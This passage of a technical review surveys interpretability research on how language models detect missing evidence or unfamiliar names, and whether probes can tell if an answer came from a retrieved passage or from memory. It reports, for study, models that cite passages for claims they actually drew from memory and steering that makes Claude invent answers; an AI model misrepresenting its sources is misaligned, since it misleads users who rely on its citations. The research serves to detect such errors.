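3. On a separate set of questions, add each candidate to *h* and see how it changes *p*, the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The candidate's score is the average of log *p* − log(1 − *p*). Keep the candidate with the highest score.
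4. To classify a new question, multiply its activation by the chosen direction (a dot product, with the direction scaled to length one). Call the question unanswerable if the result exceeds a threshold.

The chosen layers were near the middle of the models. When the test questions came from the dataset used to find the direction, F1 averaged over the two classes was 75.9–96.4%. An ordinary linear probe did slightly better, but its advantage disappeared on new datasets, where the share of unanswerable questions the probe detected fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for the direction.

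Some of the direction's remaining losses in performance came from the threshold. A direction that Lavi and colleagues derived from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that need several paragraphs to answer, caught only 18.5% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 with Llama. Resetting the threshold on SQuAD examples raised this to 78.1%. The direction still tended to rank unanswerable questions above answerable ones, but using it on a new kind of document requires labelled examples to set the threshold.

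Some of the labels were also wrong. Lavi and colleagues read 100 of the direction's apparent errors and attributed 53 to the direction and 26 to wrong labels. Most of the rest involved ambiguous questions or passages. They did not check the direction's apparent successes in the same way, so their review doesn't show how much correct labels would change the scores.

### Missing evidence or a decision to decline?

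With the direction added at the highest steering strength, the models declined 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. With the same amount subtracted, they declined 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively.

The direction clearly controls abstention, but the 95.2% result doesn't show whether the direction represents missing evidence or the decision to decline, because a model that wrongly represents evidence as missing should also decline. The result is even less informative because the researchers chose the candidate direction that most increased the probability of "unanswerable", so the selection partly accounts for the strong effect on abstention.

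The classification results are more helpful. The table gives percentages of unanswerable questions, taken from the version that Lavi and colleagues published in 2026. "Declined" is the share on which the model itself abstained when told that it could, and "flagged" is the share that the direction classified as unanswerable.

| Dataset | Llama declined | Llama flagged | Gemma declined | Gemma flagged |
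|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 57.3 | 80.3 | 64.9 | 81.6 |
| RepLiQA | 41.9 | 96.1 | 33.1 | 90.7 |
| Natural Questions | 63.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| MuSiQue | 89.1 | 77.8 | 82.3 | 71.9 |

On RepLiQA, Llama answered at least 54% of the unanswerable questions even though the direction flagged them, and the direction rarely flagged answerable questions. So the direction can't simply record whether the model answers. It could still represent how strongly the model tends to decline. A missing answer would strengthen that tendency, but often not enough to stop the model from answering. On MuSiQue, the models declined more often than the direction flagged a question, so some refusals must have had other causes.

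Another result suggests that the direction responds to more than missing evidence. Lavi and colleagues applied it to SelfAware, a set of questions without passages. Some of these questions have no settled answer because they are subjective, philosophical or scientifically open. With a reset threshold, F1 was 71–79%, but only 59–62% on CREPE, a set of questions that rest on false assumptions. Philosophical questions don't depend on a missing passage, so the direction may respond to any question without a plain answer.

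A different prompt could help show whether the direction represents missing evidence or declining to answer. Suppose the prompt tells the model to answer from memory whenever the passage doesn't help, and a researcher adds the direction while the model reads the passage about Brazil. The model should switch to "Ukraine" if the direction represents missing evidence, and refuse if it represents declining. Lavi and colleagues' prompt asked for "unanswerable" when the passage didn't help, so the model would respond the same way in either case.

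### Off-topic passages and on-topic passages without the answer

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared activations for relevant, distracting and random passages. A relevant passage contains or supports the answer, a distracting passage is similar to the question but doesn't help, and a random passage belongs to another question. Evidence is missing with both distracting and random passages, so a signal for missing evidence should be similar for both.

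In three models with 17 to 80 billion parameters, Yeh and Li took the activations at the last token of the prompt and reduced them to the two dimensions along which they varied most. In the final layer, random passages moved the activation furthest from its position without a passage, while relevant passages moved it little. The models were much more likely to decline to answer when the activation had moved far. Yeh and Li conclude that models internally recognise uninformative text and switch to refusing.

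The run without a passage also contains no evidence, yet its final-layer activation resembles the one with a relevant passage. This is a problem for reading the large shift as a signal of missing evidence. A model usually attempts an answer in both of those conditions. The final layer at this position determines the first token of the reply, so an activation that leads to a refusal must differ from one that leads to an answer. The shift may therefore mostly reflect the refusal.

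The shift largely disappeared in base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and this supports the explanation. The table shows, in percentages, how Gemma 3 27B responded to trivia questions that it could answer without a passage.

| Passage | Base: correct | Base: declined | Instruction-tuned: correct | Instruction-tuned: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4 | 3.4 | 90.4 | 3.1 |
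| Distracting | 79.5 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 61.8 |
| Random | 89.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 97.6 |

The base model mostly ignored a random passage and answered from memory. The instruction-tuned model almost always declined to answer, much as Llama 3.1 did in Fasolino's test with irrelevant passages. The shift and the refusals are hard to separate because they appear together after instruction tuning.

Activations from earlier layers show more about what the models detect before they reply. In Llama 4, random passages separated from the others after about layer 23, while relevant and distracting passages remained mixed until about layer 35 and never separated completely. The model seems to detect in earlier layers that a passage is off topic, and only much later, if at all, that an on-topic passage lacks the answer. But a plot of the two main dimensions can miss a weaker signal, and Lavi and colleagues' direction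 did separate on-topic passages with and without answers.

When Yeh and Li put one relevant passage among three random ones, the final activation stayed close to where it was with the relevant passage alone. So the shift appears when nothing in the input helps with the question, not whenever the input contains irrelevant text.

### How a familiar name switches off a default refusal

Signals of missing knowledge have to come from the question alone. The best-known account is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traces computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers break activations into *features*, directions that tend to have a recognisable meaning, and follow how features strengthen or suppress one another. For a question about which sport someone plays, the mechanism works roughly like this:

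1. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Left alone, it leads the model to say that it lacks the information.
2. If the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, "known answer" features become active.
3. The "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features. Other parts of the network supply "basketball", and the model answers.
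4. If the name is unfamiliar, as with the invented Michael Batkin, the suppression doesn't happen and the model declines.

According to Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie*, a popular account of the work, the researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features or suppressing the "can't answer" ones, and either change could make Claude hallucinate. When they did both for a question about Michael Batkin, Claude confidently made up an answer.

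In this mechanism the model needs no special signal for missing knowledge, because it declines by default when it doesn't recognise a name. The mechanism can fail when the model recognises the name but lacks the particular fact. For example, if it has often seen a person's name but never learned where they were born, the name can still switch off the refusal, and the model will then produce a plausible answer.

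Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found related features in Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild an activation *x* from a small number of features taken from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ a₁**d**₁ + a₂**d**₂ + … + **b**

Each **d** is a feature's fixed direction, each *a* measures how active that feature is, and **b** is a constant. Most *a* values are zero for any given input, which makes the active features easier to interpret.

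They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the cases in between. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown entities on which it was active from the share of known ones, measuring at the last token of the name. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types, to avoid choosing one that was active only on, say, basketball players. They searched for features that were active on unknown entities in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

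The features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar names were in the middle layers. One was active for LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another for Wilson Brown (an invented player), *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". The second feature is an active signal that something is unfamiliar, unlike the default refusal in Claude. It also responded to "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of someone the model knows well. This suggests it tracks whether the model recognises the name as written, which usually coincides with having the facts but is a different property.

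The features also affected refusals. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100%, and it also made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

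These additions were about twice as large as the activations they changed, so they show the effect of a very strong intervention. Ablation gives better evidence about how the model normally works. When the researchers changed the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. The model therefore relied on this direction for many of its ordinary refusals.

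The unknown-entity feature seems to interfere with factual recall as well as trigger refusals. In factual recall, early attention heads combine the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads move attributes from there to the end of the prompt. Adding the feature made these later heads attend less to the name. This makes it a better candidate for a representation of missing knowledge than a direction known only to change the reply. The autoencoders came from the base model, while the refusals occurred in the chat model, so fine-tuning apparently connected refusals to a familiarity signal that was already there.

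### Real and invented entities

Ferrando and colleagues inferred what a model knew from its answers, a method that lucky guesses can distort. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) used the Pythia models, whose training text is public. The researchers replaced real people, companies and products with invented names of a similar style, then counted how often samples of both appeared in the training text. Depending on the relation tested, the median count was between 112 and 1,989 for real names and at most two for invented ones.

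A linear probe at the last token of the name distinguished real from invented entities with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It worked best just before the middle layer, which agrees with the result for Gemma. The labels still apply to entities, not to particular facts about them. Another language model generated the invented names, so the probe may partly have learned that model's naming patterns, although the researchers tried to match the style.

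The paper's title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say as much as they can without saying more than they know. Someone unsure where a cyclist was born might say only "Australia" or "his home town". The Pythia models seldom gave such general answers, and completed sentences about invented people with specific places, just as they did for real people. When Srinivas and colleagues measured the probabilities the models assigned to ready-made completions, larger models assigned a higher probability to a specific false completion than to a correct general one, while smaller models tended to do the reverse.

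The larger models thus had both a clearer signal and a stronger preference for specific falsehoods. A probe can decode this information, but the models hardly use it in choosing an answer. However, Pythia models are base models and were not trained to decline or be vague when unsure. In the Gemma chat model, which was trained to refuse some questions, a similar signal did affect the output.

### Lacking a fact and failing to use it

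A model can also know a fact and still answer incorrectly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) built datasets that separate these errors from missing knowledge, using a method called WACK ("wrong answers despite having correct knowledge"). They first collected six answers to each trivia question, one using the most probable tokens and five with some randomness. If all six were wrong, they classified the model as lacking the knowledge. If all six were right, they asked the question again with a changed prompt and counted a wrong answer as an error despite knowledge.

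Some of the prompt changes were mild, such as an instruction to be truthful. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The harshest version put three wrong question-and-answer pairs before the question. Across versions, the three models tested gave wrong answers to roughly 4–24% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. These errors differ from prior override because the prompts contained no evidence about the question.

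Telling the models to be factual regardless of problems in the text corrected 9–51% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer, but at most 3.2% of the errors they made because they didn't know it. This difference is expected if the labels are right, but it also follows partly from how WACK assigns them. A question enters the first group only if the model answered it correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under another, so changing the prompt again is likely to restore some correct answers.

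A linear probe on activations at the end of the answer only modestly separated correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from a lack of knowledge. Its accuracy was about 50% for most prompts and 60–70% for the harshest one, compared with 33% for guessing. This separation is much weaker than the one between real and invented entities. Detecting that a name is unfamiliar is easier than detecting that the model has a fact it failed to produce.

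The follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used steering to check the labels. Steering adds a vector to some attention heads but supplies no new facts, so it should help only when the model already has the right answer. For each kind of error, the vector pointed from the average activation for wrong answers towards the average for correct ones. On trivia questions, steering corrected 13–21% of errors made despite knowledge and 5–7% of errors attributed to missing knowledge. The difference supports the distinction, but steering still failed on about four in five of the errors where the model had shown that it could answer. The 5–7% figure also suggests that the model knew some answers it was labelled as not knowing. Kim and colleagues' work on rewording would predict this, because the test used only one form of each question.

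*HACK* also sorts errors by certainty, using three measures, including the probability of the answer's first token. Of the errors that models made despite having the relevant knowledge, 9–43% were high-certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. These high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict, so they are probably not just noise. They are a problem for any system that relies on low certainty to detect unsupported answers. In *HACK*, methods that made a model abstain when it was uncertain did well on errors overall but poorly on these. Probes trained on activations did better on them.

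### Wrong answers that look like recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that activations mostly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model that has often seen Barack Obama's name with Chicago may use much the same process to say correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there. If it says that the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it is guessing without any such association.

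To sort errors in this way, they blocked attention from later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer *associated* if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and *unassociated* otherwise. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors, and gave 3,506 correct answers.

Associated errors closely resembled correct answers. The model built up the subject's representation with similar strength, moved a similar amount of information from it to the end of the prompt, and ended with overlapping activations. Unassociated errors formed a separate cluster. The table shows the AUROC of several detectors at distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B.

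| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row uses page views instead of the model. Page views detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did, so much of the apparent signal for missing knowledge could be a signal for obscurity. The probes did better than guessing on associated errors, so activations contain some information about them, but a score of 0.69 is too low to rely on.

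Part of the resemblance follows from the labels, since Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by their dependence on the subject. They acknowledge this for the attention measurements and rely more on others, such as the activations at the last token. A training experiment gives some independent support for the resemblance. After they trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on questions that had led to associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

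These labels divide errors differently from WACK's. Cheang and colleagues took one answer per question and didn't test whether the model could answer correctly under another prompt. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago may have the correct fact and fail to use it, or may have only the false association. WACK classes both confident false associations and blind guesses as a lack of knowledge if all six answers are wrong. An internal signal of unfamiliarity could catch the guess about Brenda Johnston, but it would miss the error about Obama because the model recognises his name and has many associations with it.

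## Reading from activations whether an answer came from the input or from memory

When the passage and the model's stored knowledge both support "Ukraine", the output doesn't show which one the answer came from, so several groups have tried to read the source from activations. To train a probe for this, researchers need runs where they already know the answer's source, and the results depend heavily on how they obtain those runs.

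### A false statement set against memory

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, label where an answer came from by making the prompt contradict what the model remembers. They first ask a model for a fact, such as who owns Goodreads, and record its answer ("Amazon"). They then put a false statement before the same question: "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft. Goodreads is owned by". They label the source as the input if the model continues with "Microsoft" and as memory if it continues with "Amazon". They discard any other answer.

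The researchers trained linear probes on four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and tested each probe on kinds of facts absent from its training data. The best probe, on Pythia 1.4B, reached 87% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. As a control, they probed the first token of the prompt, which the model processes before the false statement, and accuracy stayed at about 50%. This rules out cues in the first token but not in the subject's full name. The models generally answered from memory more often when the subject was common in their training text, so the probe could partly be detecting how well known the subject is.

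A bigger problem is that both sources are available in every run, so the label records only which one the model used. The probe already did better than chance at the word "Microsoft", before the model had reached the question. There is no answer yet at that point, so the probe must be predicting which source the model will use, perhaps from how implausible the statement is. When a passage agrees with memory, the two sources don't conflict, so there is no such outcome to predict. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't cover that case, or passages unrelated to what the model knows.

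### One source at a time

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, train on runs without conflicts. Their pipeline, AttriWiki, tries to make only one source available in each run:

1. Take passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and pick up to three names in each.
2. Test whether the model can produce each name without seeing it. One prompt asks a direct question, another is a dialogue in which one speaker describes the name and the other supplies it, and a third is the passage cut off just before the name appears. A single correct response makes the name "known".
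3. If the name is known, delete every mention of it, so that the model has to recall it. If it is unknown, keep it and delete a different name, so that both kinds of passage have been edited.
4. Add an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", and let the model complete it. Record the activations at every layer, both at the first generated token and at the last token of the name.
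5. Train probes to tell the two kinds of run apart.

This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The simplest of the three probes is a linear classifier that uses only the final layer. The second applies a linear classifier to a learned weighted average of all layers. The third replaces that linear classifier with a small neural network. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

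| Probe | First generated token | Last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, final layer | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Linear, weighted layers | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Small network, weighted layers | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65–0.67, so the wording carries some information about the label, but much less than the activations do.

The second probe also worked on other datasets. Its accuracy was at least 92% on SQuAD questions that the models could not answer without the paragraph, and at least 95% on WebQuestions, which has no passages. But within each of these tests, every answer has the same correct label, so a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would have scored perfectly on both. To rule this out, Brink and colleagues paired questions that the models could answer from memory with random paragraphs, and the probe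 still labelled 92% of the answers as coming from memory. On conflict prompts like those of Tighidet and colleagues, it scored 0.77–0.81, compared with 0.64–0.76 for the older probe, although its training data contained no conflicts. It did worse on facts about companies and products (0.37–0.63), which AttriWiki hardly covers.

Answers from the wrong source were more often incorrect, though many answers from the right source were also wrong. When the model knew the answer but received an irrelevant paragraph, errors were up to about 70% more common among the answers that the probe attributed to the paragraph. When the model lacked the answer but had the right paragraph, errors were about 30% more common among the answers attributed to memory. An answer copied from an unrelated paragraph is almost certain to be wrong, so the first result is expected of any probe that works.

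### What the AttriWiki probe could be detecting

In AttriWiki's training data, whether the model knows the name always changes together with whether the passage contains it. In every "memory" example the model knows the name and the passage lacks it, and in every "input" example the passage contains the name and the model doesn't know it.

| | Passage contains the answer | Passage lacks the answer |
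|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Not in training; the probe labelled 87.1% "input" | Training examples for "memory" |
| Model doesn't know the answer | Training examples for "input" | Not in training and not tested |

The probe could therefore succeed by detecting a familiar name, or whether the passage contains evidence for the answer, rather than the source of the answer. Ferrando et al. and Srinivas et al. decoded familiarity from the last token of a name, which is also where the AttriWiki probes do best.

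The 87.1% figure comes from SQuAD questions that the models could answer both with and without the paragraph. It counts against familiarity as the main explanation, because the probe labelled most of these answers "input" even though the models could produce them from memory. Brink and colleagues go further and conclude that models use the paragraph rather than memory when either would be enough. But they have no independent label for the source of these answers, so the figure only shows how the probe classifies them.

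A probe that detected whether the passage supports the answer would produce much the same results. It would label most of these answers "input" and most answers given with random paragraphs "memory". It would also do well on conflict prompts, where the answers with the label "input" are exactly those that match the false statement.

Another test used paragraphs that contain the correct answer as a string but in an unrelated context. Accuracy fell to 72.4% for the linear probe with weighted layers and to 54.1% for the small network. This suggests that the small network was relying heavily on repeated words, while the linear probe had learned something beyond repetition. The linear probe could still be detecting whether the passage supports the answer, rather than whether the model used the passage. To separate the two, researchers would need answers that the passage supports but that the model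 took from memory.

### Editing the passages behind cited claims

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) look for such answers in a more ordinary retrieval setting. Six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered factual questions from five retrieved passages and cited them. The researchers picked a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages and their titles, and asked the question again. They labelled the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the new number, and from memory if it repeated the old one. In one case, the edited passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but Qwen2.5 7B still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages.

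Between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory by this measure, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate also depended on the size of the edit. It was 4.6% when the year moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200. Abbas and colleagues say the label is better described as resistance to contradicting evidence. An earlier version of the test left the original numbers in the titles, where the model could still read them, which inflated the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 8.2% to 18.7%.

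They then tried to detect the memory claims without repeating the question. At the position of the disputed number, they measured its log-probability and the entropy of the model's prediction. With the passages in the prompt, both measures had an AUROC of 0.50 for Qwen2.5 7B, and the other models did little better. The smallest model scored below 0.5, but it had only six memory claims. Without the passages, the same measures reached 0.73 and 0.78. The change in entropy between the two conditions had an average AUROC of 0.79 across the six models. This ranks claims usefully, but false alarms always made up more than half of the claims it flagged, because memory claims are rare.

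Abbas and colleagues explain that a model is as confident in a number from memory as in one from the prompt, so the two look alike once the passage is in the prompt. They conclude that a detector that reads the model's state during generation measures the wrong quantity. If they are right, the AttriWiki probe should also fail, because it reads activations while the passage is present.

They also found that software for checking whether a passage supports a claim did no better than guessing. They attribute this to the model picking citations that agree with the answers it gives from memory. That explanation doesn't fit their own test well, because none of the passages Qwen2.5 7B cited for its 35 memory claims contained the number in the claim, which the edit had removed. A checker that compared numbers carefully should have caught these cases, so the problem may be that these checkers were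 weak, rather than that checking support can't work.

### Whether the two results conflict

The conclusion about the model's state goes beyond what Abbas and colleagues measured. Log-probability and entropy each reduce the model's prediction to a single number. Two runs can give "1977" the same probability while their activations differ. Abbas and colleagues note that they did not test hidden states or attention.

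The data also differ. The AttriWiki probe trains on runs with only one source available, while search results often repeat information already in a model's memory. Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 of its 425 claims without any passages. These claims belong in the top left cell of the table above, where the probe has no training examples.

The two studies report similar rates for that cell. The AttriWiki probe labelled 87.1% of such answers "input", and 191 of the 220 claims (86.8%) followed the edited passages. The models and questions differ, so the match is probably a coincidence. More importantly, similar rates don't show that the probe labels the right answers "input". A probe that labelled every answer in this cell "input" would be right about 87% of the time and would miss all 29 memory claims, which are the ones a detector is meant to find.

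The signal that Abbas and colleagues found is also weakest on claims the model could produce without the passages, where its AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.78 on all claims. They say the signal measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

AttriWiki's high scores therefore most likely come from an easier task, in which knowledge and evidence never overlap. Neither paper reports a direct test of this explanation. Such a test would run the AttriWiki probe on the original answers from *Cited but Unused* and check whether its score predicts which claims survive the edit, particularly among claims the model already knew.

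### Assigning a source when passage and memory agree

Even that test would rely on a questionable label. The edit shows what the model does when the passages contradict its memory, but it does not identify which source the model used for its original answer, when the two agreed.

An alternative is to withhold the passage. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) calls information influential if the model gives the answer that the information points to and would not give it without that information. For 191 of the 425 claims by Qwen2.5 7B, the model produced the number without any passages but also switched to the new number when the passages changed. Withholding the passages assigns these claims to memory and editing the passages assigns them to the input, so the two tests disagree on 45% of the claims.

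If the model's stored knowledge and the passage are each enough to produce "Ukraine", removing the passage doesn't change the answer, and neither would erasing the fact from the weights while leaving the passage in place. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses this problem, known as overdetermination. Tests that remove one cause at a time miss both causes when each is sufficient.

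In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied four methods that score how much each part of the input contributed to an answer, mostly by removing parts. They trained models on some documents, then gave them inputs that mixed text from those documents with text from documents excluded from training. The scores could not separate the two kinds of text. Accuracy was about 50% and never above 52%. A low score can mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knows its contents.

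Activations might do better, because they could show which process ran rather than what would happen if something were changed. Some results seem to support this. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, May 2026) compared activations with and without a document. The differences separated documents that models had probably seen in training from newer ones, with an AUROC of 0.71–0.95. The paper acknowledges that a model may have seen a document without using its memory of it. The group's October 2026 follow-up, which has the same title, used models whose training data are public and found no reliable signal, with an AUROC of about 0.51. The earlier result may therefore be partly due to differences between older and newer documents.

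The follow-up did predict whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory when the two conflicted, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98. The predictor was the size of the difference in activations at the end of the prompt between runs where the passage agreed with the model's memory and runs where the passage contradicted it. But this difference may reflect little more than whether the model is about to change its answer, since it gives the same answer in both runs if it keeps to its memory and different answers if it follows the passage.

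In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) kept the answer the same and changed the document. Four models answered "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, given either a document that supported the answer or an irrelevant one. When asked afterwards where the answer came from, they answered "context" in the first case and "knowledge" in the second. The researchers then edited the cache, which stores the numbers from earlier positions that attention uses when processing later tokens.

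Replacing the document in the cache after the model had answered never changed the source it reported, although it could quote the new document. Copying the cached activations for the question and answer from one run to the other changed the reported source every time, even though the wording was the same. The models therefore report a source using something they stored while answering, rather than by rereading the document.

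The models may have stored that the answer came from the document, or only that the document contained the answer. Afendulev and colleagues do not determine which. Their prompt also told the models to use the document if it was relevant and their own knowledge otherwise, so the models had to judge its relevance anyway. When they later reported "context", they could have been repeating that judgement. As with the AttriWiki probe, the stored state may represent what evidence was available rather than its role in producing the answer.

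### Answers from both sources or neither

Labeling each answer as coming from either the input or memory doesn't work for the many answers that draw on both. If a passage says that Ali lives in Paris, France, the label "input" is enough for the country. But if it says only that Ali lives in Paris, a model that answers "France" takes the city from the passage and the country from memory.

In about a quarter of the runs with edited passages, Qwen2.5 14B reported the new number but also gave the one it remembered and questioned the passage. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages, since they assert the new number. Three annotators judged a sample of the model's answers, and their majority disagreed with the automatic label on 20 of 116. In 15 of those 20, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it, and the annotators attributed the answer to memory.

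Researchers also discard answers that fit neither label, which makes the remaining data tidier than ordinary use. Abbas and colleagues dropped 19–24% of their records. Tighidet and colleagues dropped a case in which the prompt said Harney County's capital city was in Taiwan and Llama 3 8B answered "Burns". That answer almost certainly came from memory, since Burns is the county's seat, in Oregon, but it didn't match the model's earlier answer, "Oregon". Conflicting passages produce more such cases. When Yu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B evidence for two different answers, 28% of its responses fitted neither.

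The most serious omission is the invented answer, where the passage lacks the evidence and the model lacks the knowledge (the bottom right cell of the table). If a model answers "Moldova" there, a two-way probe must still label the answer as coming from the input or from memory. If the probe detects whether the passage supports the answer, it will choose "memory", and a deployed detector would treat the invention like a correctly recalled fact. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because a proof discussed with the interventions below shows that one axis cannot measure two contributions. AttriWiki could supply the missing examples with little extra work, by deleting names the model doesn't know in addition to names it does.

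## Whether missing evidence and missing knowledge share one signal

Some probes detect that a passage lacks the answer, and others detect that a name is unfamiliar, but both could be responding to the same signal. A model might compute a single estimate of whether it can answer, which drops both when the passage doesn't help and when the subject is obscure. A detector that read this estimate could flag an unsupported answer, but it couldn't distinguish missing evidence from missing knowledge.

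### Three hypotheses and their predictions

The model may have one general "can I answer" variable that missing evidence and missing knowledge both lower. It may instead have a separate variable for each. Or the two representations may partly overlap.

A little geometry shows how to test these hypotheses. Suppose that missing evidence shifts the average activation by **d**ₑ and a knowledge gap shifts it by **d**ₖ, where

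**d**ₑ = **s** + **e** and **d**ₖ = **s** + **k**

Here **s** is the shared part, and **e** and **k** are the parts specific to each cause. If these three parts are at right angles to one another, the angle θ between the two shifts satisfies

cos θ = |**s**|² / (|**d**ₑ| |**d**ₖ|)

If both shifts come from one general variable, **e** and **k** are zero, so the cosine between them is 1 (an angle of 0°). If they come from separate variables, **s** is zero, so the cosine is 0 (90°). If the shared part, **s**, makes up half the squared length of each shift, the cosine is 0.5 (60°).

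A simple probe for knowledge gaps scores each activation by how far it lies along **d**ₖ. On questions with missing evidence, its average scores for the two groups differ by |**d**ₑ| cos θ, while those of a probe trained on missing evidence would differ by |**d**ₑ|. Transfer therefore gets worse as the angle grows, but AUROC can stay high. If the groups are four standard deviations apart along **d**ₑ and the scores in each group are normally distributed, AUROC is 0.998 for the probe trained on missing evidence and still 0.92 for the knowledge-gap probe when cos θ is 0.5.

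| Hypothesis | Probe trained on one cause and tested on the other | Angle | Steering with one cause's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general variable | Works as well as on its own cause | Near 0° | Same effect for both causes |
| Separate variables | Chance | Near 90° | Affects only its own cause |
| Shared part with additions | In between | In between | Affects both, its own cause more |

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) compares probes for invented authors, titles and other parts of a citation. It interprets high transfer between them as a sign of a shared representation and chance-level transfer as a sign of separate ones. The example above shows that high transfer can come from either one general variable or a shared part.

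A shared part may also reflect the decision to decline rather than its causes. Lavi and colleagues' direction has the same ambiguity. The cause and the response can have different directions. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a probe for whether the model knows that a maths problem is unsolvable points in a different direction from a probe for whether the model says so.

### A prediction that rises with source text

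The idea of one general variable goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Kaplan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained models to predict their own probability of knowing the answer to a question, using questions without source text. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", a 52-billion-parameter model predicted 18%. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the model predicted 78%, without further training.

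Relevant articles also raised the average prediction across a set of trivia questions, and shorter articles raised it more. On maths problems, the prediction rose as the researchers revealed more of a worked solution but fell when the hint came from a different problem, so the model wasn't just responding to extra text.

This result is consistent with a single general variable but doesn't require one. Whether an answer will be correct depends on both the passage and the model's memory, so a good predictor has to use both, even if the model represents them separately. Kadavath and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to make the prediction, which may have taught them to combine the two. Performance also varied by task. After training on trivia alone, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on grade-school maths problems.

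### Four kinds of unanswerable question

Later studies use "unanswerable" for questions that have little in common apart from the fact that a model should not simply answer them.

| Kind of question | Example | What stands in the way | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage without the answer | The border question with a text about a Hindu epic | The evidence is missing, though the model may know the answer | Search for a better passage |
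| Ambiguous question | "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" | Several films have this title, and the model may know all their dates | Ask which film |
| Invented entity | "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" | There is no such novel | Point out that it doesn't seem to exist |
| Question no one can answer | "Did we invent math or discover it?" | Nobody has settled the matter | Explain the disagreement |

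None of these is an ordinary knowledge gap, such as not knowing where a real but obscure cyclist was born. Researchers often use invented entities instead, because they can be sure the model has no facts about them. But a search could find the cyclist's birthplace, not who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. A result for one row of the table may therefore not hold for another row or for ordinary knowledge gaps.

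### From missing evidence to an unfamiliar name

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) came close to testing whether probes trained on missing evidence also detect missing knowledge. They trained linear probes on Gemma 2, using SQuAD passages with and without the answer, and tested them on other kinds of questions. One test set uses short articles that mention either a well-known actor, such as Gerard Butler, or an invented one, such as Tania Scott. Each article is followed by a question about whether the model knows the person's age.

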